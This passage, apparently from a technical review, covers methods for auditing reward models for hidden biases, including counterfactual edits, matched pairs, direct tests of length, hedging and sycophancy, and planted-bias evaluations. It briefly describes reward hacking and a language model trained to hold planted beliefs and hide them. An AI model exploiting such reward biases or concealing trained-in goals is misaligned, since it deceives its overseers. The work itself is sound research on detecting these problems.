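| Llama | "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE", "imagination" |
| Qwen | "ERCHANTABILITY", "Create", "Learning", "help", "Creators" |

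The two words that inspired the hypothesis no longer hold their earlier places. "LOVE" is near the top for Llama, and "freedom" is in none of the lists. The difference between the groups of words persisted after retraining even though the individual top words changed, which is a good reason to test a group before drawing conclusions from a top answer. The lists also help with the earlier puzzle about "Sonder", which again scores very highly in the Gemma-based model but is not in the top five of the Llama-based model trained on the same preferences. Its high score therefore probably comes from Gemma. Qwen's top token is most of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licenses, and is almost certainly an artifact.

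### Testing by small edits

Swapping one word for another is a clean comparison, but most answers are longer than one word, and changing one feature tends to change others. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite an answer to change only the suspected feature, then score both versions.

An early example, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025), starts with two answers to the same prompt and a list of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model finds the relevant words in an answer and edits around them, making the higher-scoring answer worse or the lower-scoring one better. The new answer is called a counterfactual if the edit reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it does not.

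In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the higher-scoring of two answers recommends revising bonding types and practicing with a friend. If that answer is made vaguer, it still outscores the other one, but if it is changed to recommend copying from the friend, it no longer does. Across many such pairs, the share of edits to an attribute that reverse the preference measures how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

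That share also depends on how far apart the two answers' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers the leading answer's score by 2 points won't reverse a lead of 3, while one that lowers it by 0.6 points will reverse a lead of 0.5. An auditor should therefore report the change in score as well. A fixed list of attributes may also omit features that the extreme texts reveal. None of the 15 attributes would have singled out asterisks, for instance.

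*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two scored answers and propose which behaviors raised the score, in free text rather than from a fixed list. To test each proposal, a second language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round of training.

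The researchers evaluated three proposals for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows how many passed in both directions.

| Reward model | Attributes from the fixed list | Proposals from GPT-4o | Best version of RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 19% | 38% | 45% |

Training on the test results helped, but more than half of the proposals still failed. GPT-4o is good at describing differences between two texts, yet nearly two-thirds of its explanations failed. An auditor's first guess about why a text scored highly deserves similar suspicion. Some of the failures may have been caused by clumsy edits, which can lower a score even when the explanation is right.

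A partial remedy for clumsy edits is to rewrite the text twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both carry the rewriter's habits, so their effects largely cancel out. He and colleagues credit this method to Reber and colleagues.

RewardExplainer derived six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back and adding precise-looking uncertainty. It is hard to change only one feature of a text. The sample edit for the last bias, for example, adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, which changes the style but also makes a new factual claim.

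He and colleagues also used these biases to correct the reward model. They added each bias to rejected answers and trained the model to keep preferring the better ones. RM-Mistral's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the result is much weaker support for the six biases than it would seem without that comparison. On a second benchmark, which measures biases in judging, the targeted data raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1, so most of that gain came from targeting the biases.

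In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) likewise had a language model propose candidate biases and refine them over several rounds. They recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B often favored answers with redundant spacing or invented facts. An auditor could start either method from the top and bottom of a best-of-n pool, using the search to find candidate biases across many texts and edits to test whether they affect the score.

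### When matched pairs and sampled answers disagree

Edit tests and sampling can give opposite results for the same feature. Hahm and colleagues used both methods to test four outside reward models in their study of a language model that mentioned "AI" in its better answers. For the edit test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a matched pair of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with instructions to use the word "AI" frequently in one answer and keep everything else the same. For the sampling test, they compared the scores of the language model's own answers with and without the word.

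| Reward model | Matched pairs won by the "AI" version | Average lead of "AI" version, matched pairs | Average lead of "AI" answers, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24% | −4.5 | 31.1 |
| SARM | 14% | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| URM | 13% | −1.6 | 6.5 |
| QRM | 30% | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Each model has its own scale, so the leads are comparable only within a row. All four models gave higher scores to answers without the word in matched pairs, but to answers with it in the samples.

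Both results are correct, because they measure different things. As a rough approximation,

lead in samples = effect of the feature + effect of whatever accompanies it.

Matched pairs estimate the first term at −4.5 points for the Skywork model. If the two effects add and the word has the same effect in both sets, the second term must be about 35.6 points. It is large because the answers without the word were harmful or unhelpful by design.

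Matched pairs show whether the reward model rewards the word itself, and the samples show whether selecting among this language model's answers by score will make the word more common.

However, the matched pairs also differ slightly in quality. An answer about cooking that keeps mentioning AI is slightly worse, and GPT-4.1 also preferred the versions without the word in 79% of a similar set of pairs. The results are therefore good evidence that the four reward models do not reward the word, but weaker evidence that they penalize the word itself, because the lower scores may reflect irrelevance.

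Even a weak link between a feature and quality can make the feature more common among winners. Hahm and colleagues made the answers with "AI" only slightly better, and this time used a reward model trained on that language model's answers. The share of winners containing the word still rose from 11% to 33% as n went from 1 to 16. Such a reward model can also learn to prefer the word itself. In the main experiment, the word appeared only in the chosen answer in 41% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.1%. The resulting reward model preferred the "AI" version in 77% of matched pairs. Where the preference data are available, counting a feature in chosen and rejected answers is therefore a simple way to look for a possible cause of such a preference.

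### What direct measurement finds

Researchers can also judge extreme texts as evidence by comparing them with directly measured biases. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including three from Skywork's second series, mostly on questions with known answers.

Their results on length show that not all reward models prefer longer answers. For grade-school math problems, they compared a wrong answer with a short correct one and with a correct one padded to nearly three times the length. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. An auditor who took long extreme texts as evidence of a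 general preference for length would get the direction of the preference wrong for these models.

The evidence on hedging also suggests that a claim drawn from extreme texts should name the kind of prompt it covers. Words like "Depends" and "subjective" scored well for both the best and the worst thing, which might suggest that reward models score caution highly. However, when Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. These findings seem to conflict, but they concern different models and different questions. "It depends" is a sensible reply when a question has no right answer, whereas the hedge in the second test expresses doubt about a fact.

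Some biases could not have appeared in the searches described so far because the prompts could not trigger them. The prompt "What is the greatest thing ever?", for example, contains no user opinion to agree with, so it cannot reveal sycophancy. To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The "greatest thing" prompt also lists no options, so it cannot reveal a bias toward options in particular positions, which shifted results by 2% to 28%.

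Another reason the preference for the style of particular language models is hard to see in extreme texts is that it is weak on average. Its correlation with the score averaged only about 0.1, although it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A weak influence spread over thousands of answers can matter in training without dominating any single text.

Fein and colleagues also looked for causes inside the networks by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal state that separates, say, hedged from direct answers. Removing such directions reduced the length, hedging and position biases with little effect on overall accuracy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user worked less well, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Sycophancy seems to share its internal signal with something useful, so the claim that the reward model "rewards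 agreement" would be incomplete.

Judging whether a reward model is wrong to reward a feature requires human judgments of the same pairs, because a higher score shows only that the model rewards the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used such pairs to isolate several suspect features and found that the reward model disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. The model and the majority did not conflict in the rest, so an auditor who called every tested preference a flaw would often be criticizing the model for preferring what most people prefer.

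### Tests on planted preferences

All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows everything a real reward model has learned. Researchers can solve this by planting a preference in the model, so that they know what a search ought to find. However, no published study appears to have planted biases in reward models and measured how often a search for extreme texts recovers them.

The experiments by Hahm and colleagues come closest, although they had a different purpose. Selection made "AI" more common with their own reward model, which had a known preference for the word, and also with the four outside models, which had none. If this search had been used to detect bias, it would have flagged all five models, four of them wrongly.

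When the researchers sampled instead from two language models in which the word had no link to quality, best-of-n selection with SARM, one of the outside reward models, slightly reduced the word's frequency. Training the same two language models by reinforcement learning against reward models built on the biased data increased it, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. With neutral generators, then, the word's frequency changed in the expected direction in both cases, though the two cases used different optimization methods.

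Related tests on language models are encouraging. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The method compares the model with its original version on ordinary web text. It finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position and counts how often each token appears among them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

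Within one context, this ranking is the same as the raw log ratio that produced so much junk for Christian and colleagues. Probability weighting removes that junk, but so does counting over about 30,000 positions, since a meaningless token is unlikely to rise consistently across them. Counting also keeps rare tokens that the weighting would discard, such as "chocolate" in the middle of an unrelated web page, which neither model is likely to write. Counting therefore suits a search for hidden differences between models, while weighting is suited to finding differences in what they actually say.

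A token identifies a topic but not a claim about it. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, ranked fifth, and the planted belief was that reward models penalize a particular feature of Kotlin code. The token alone doesn't show which feature, or whether reward models favor or penalize it. The choice of text also mattered. Tokens for colors appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, and the matching belief concerned answers in Spanish.

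A search that finds one planted bias may not find another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines language models with planted gender or race biases in a clinical setting. Among the models with a gender bias, an auditing tool revealed less about those that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among the models with a race bias, the tool revealed more about those that were more accurate at their task (0.49). A crude planted bias that damages the model could make a search look more effective than it is.

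A fair test would train pairs of reward models on the same data, except for a preference planted in one model of each pair. Hahm and colleagues found that bias began to spread when 5% of the training pairs favored a particular word, so testing a range of percentages around that level would include both easy and hard cases. Scores on matched pairs of texts would confirm that the model had learned the preference. Auditors would then read the extreme texts without knowing which model they came from, and the researchers would count missed biases and false alarms separately.
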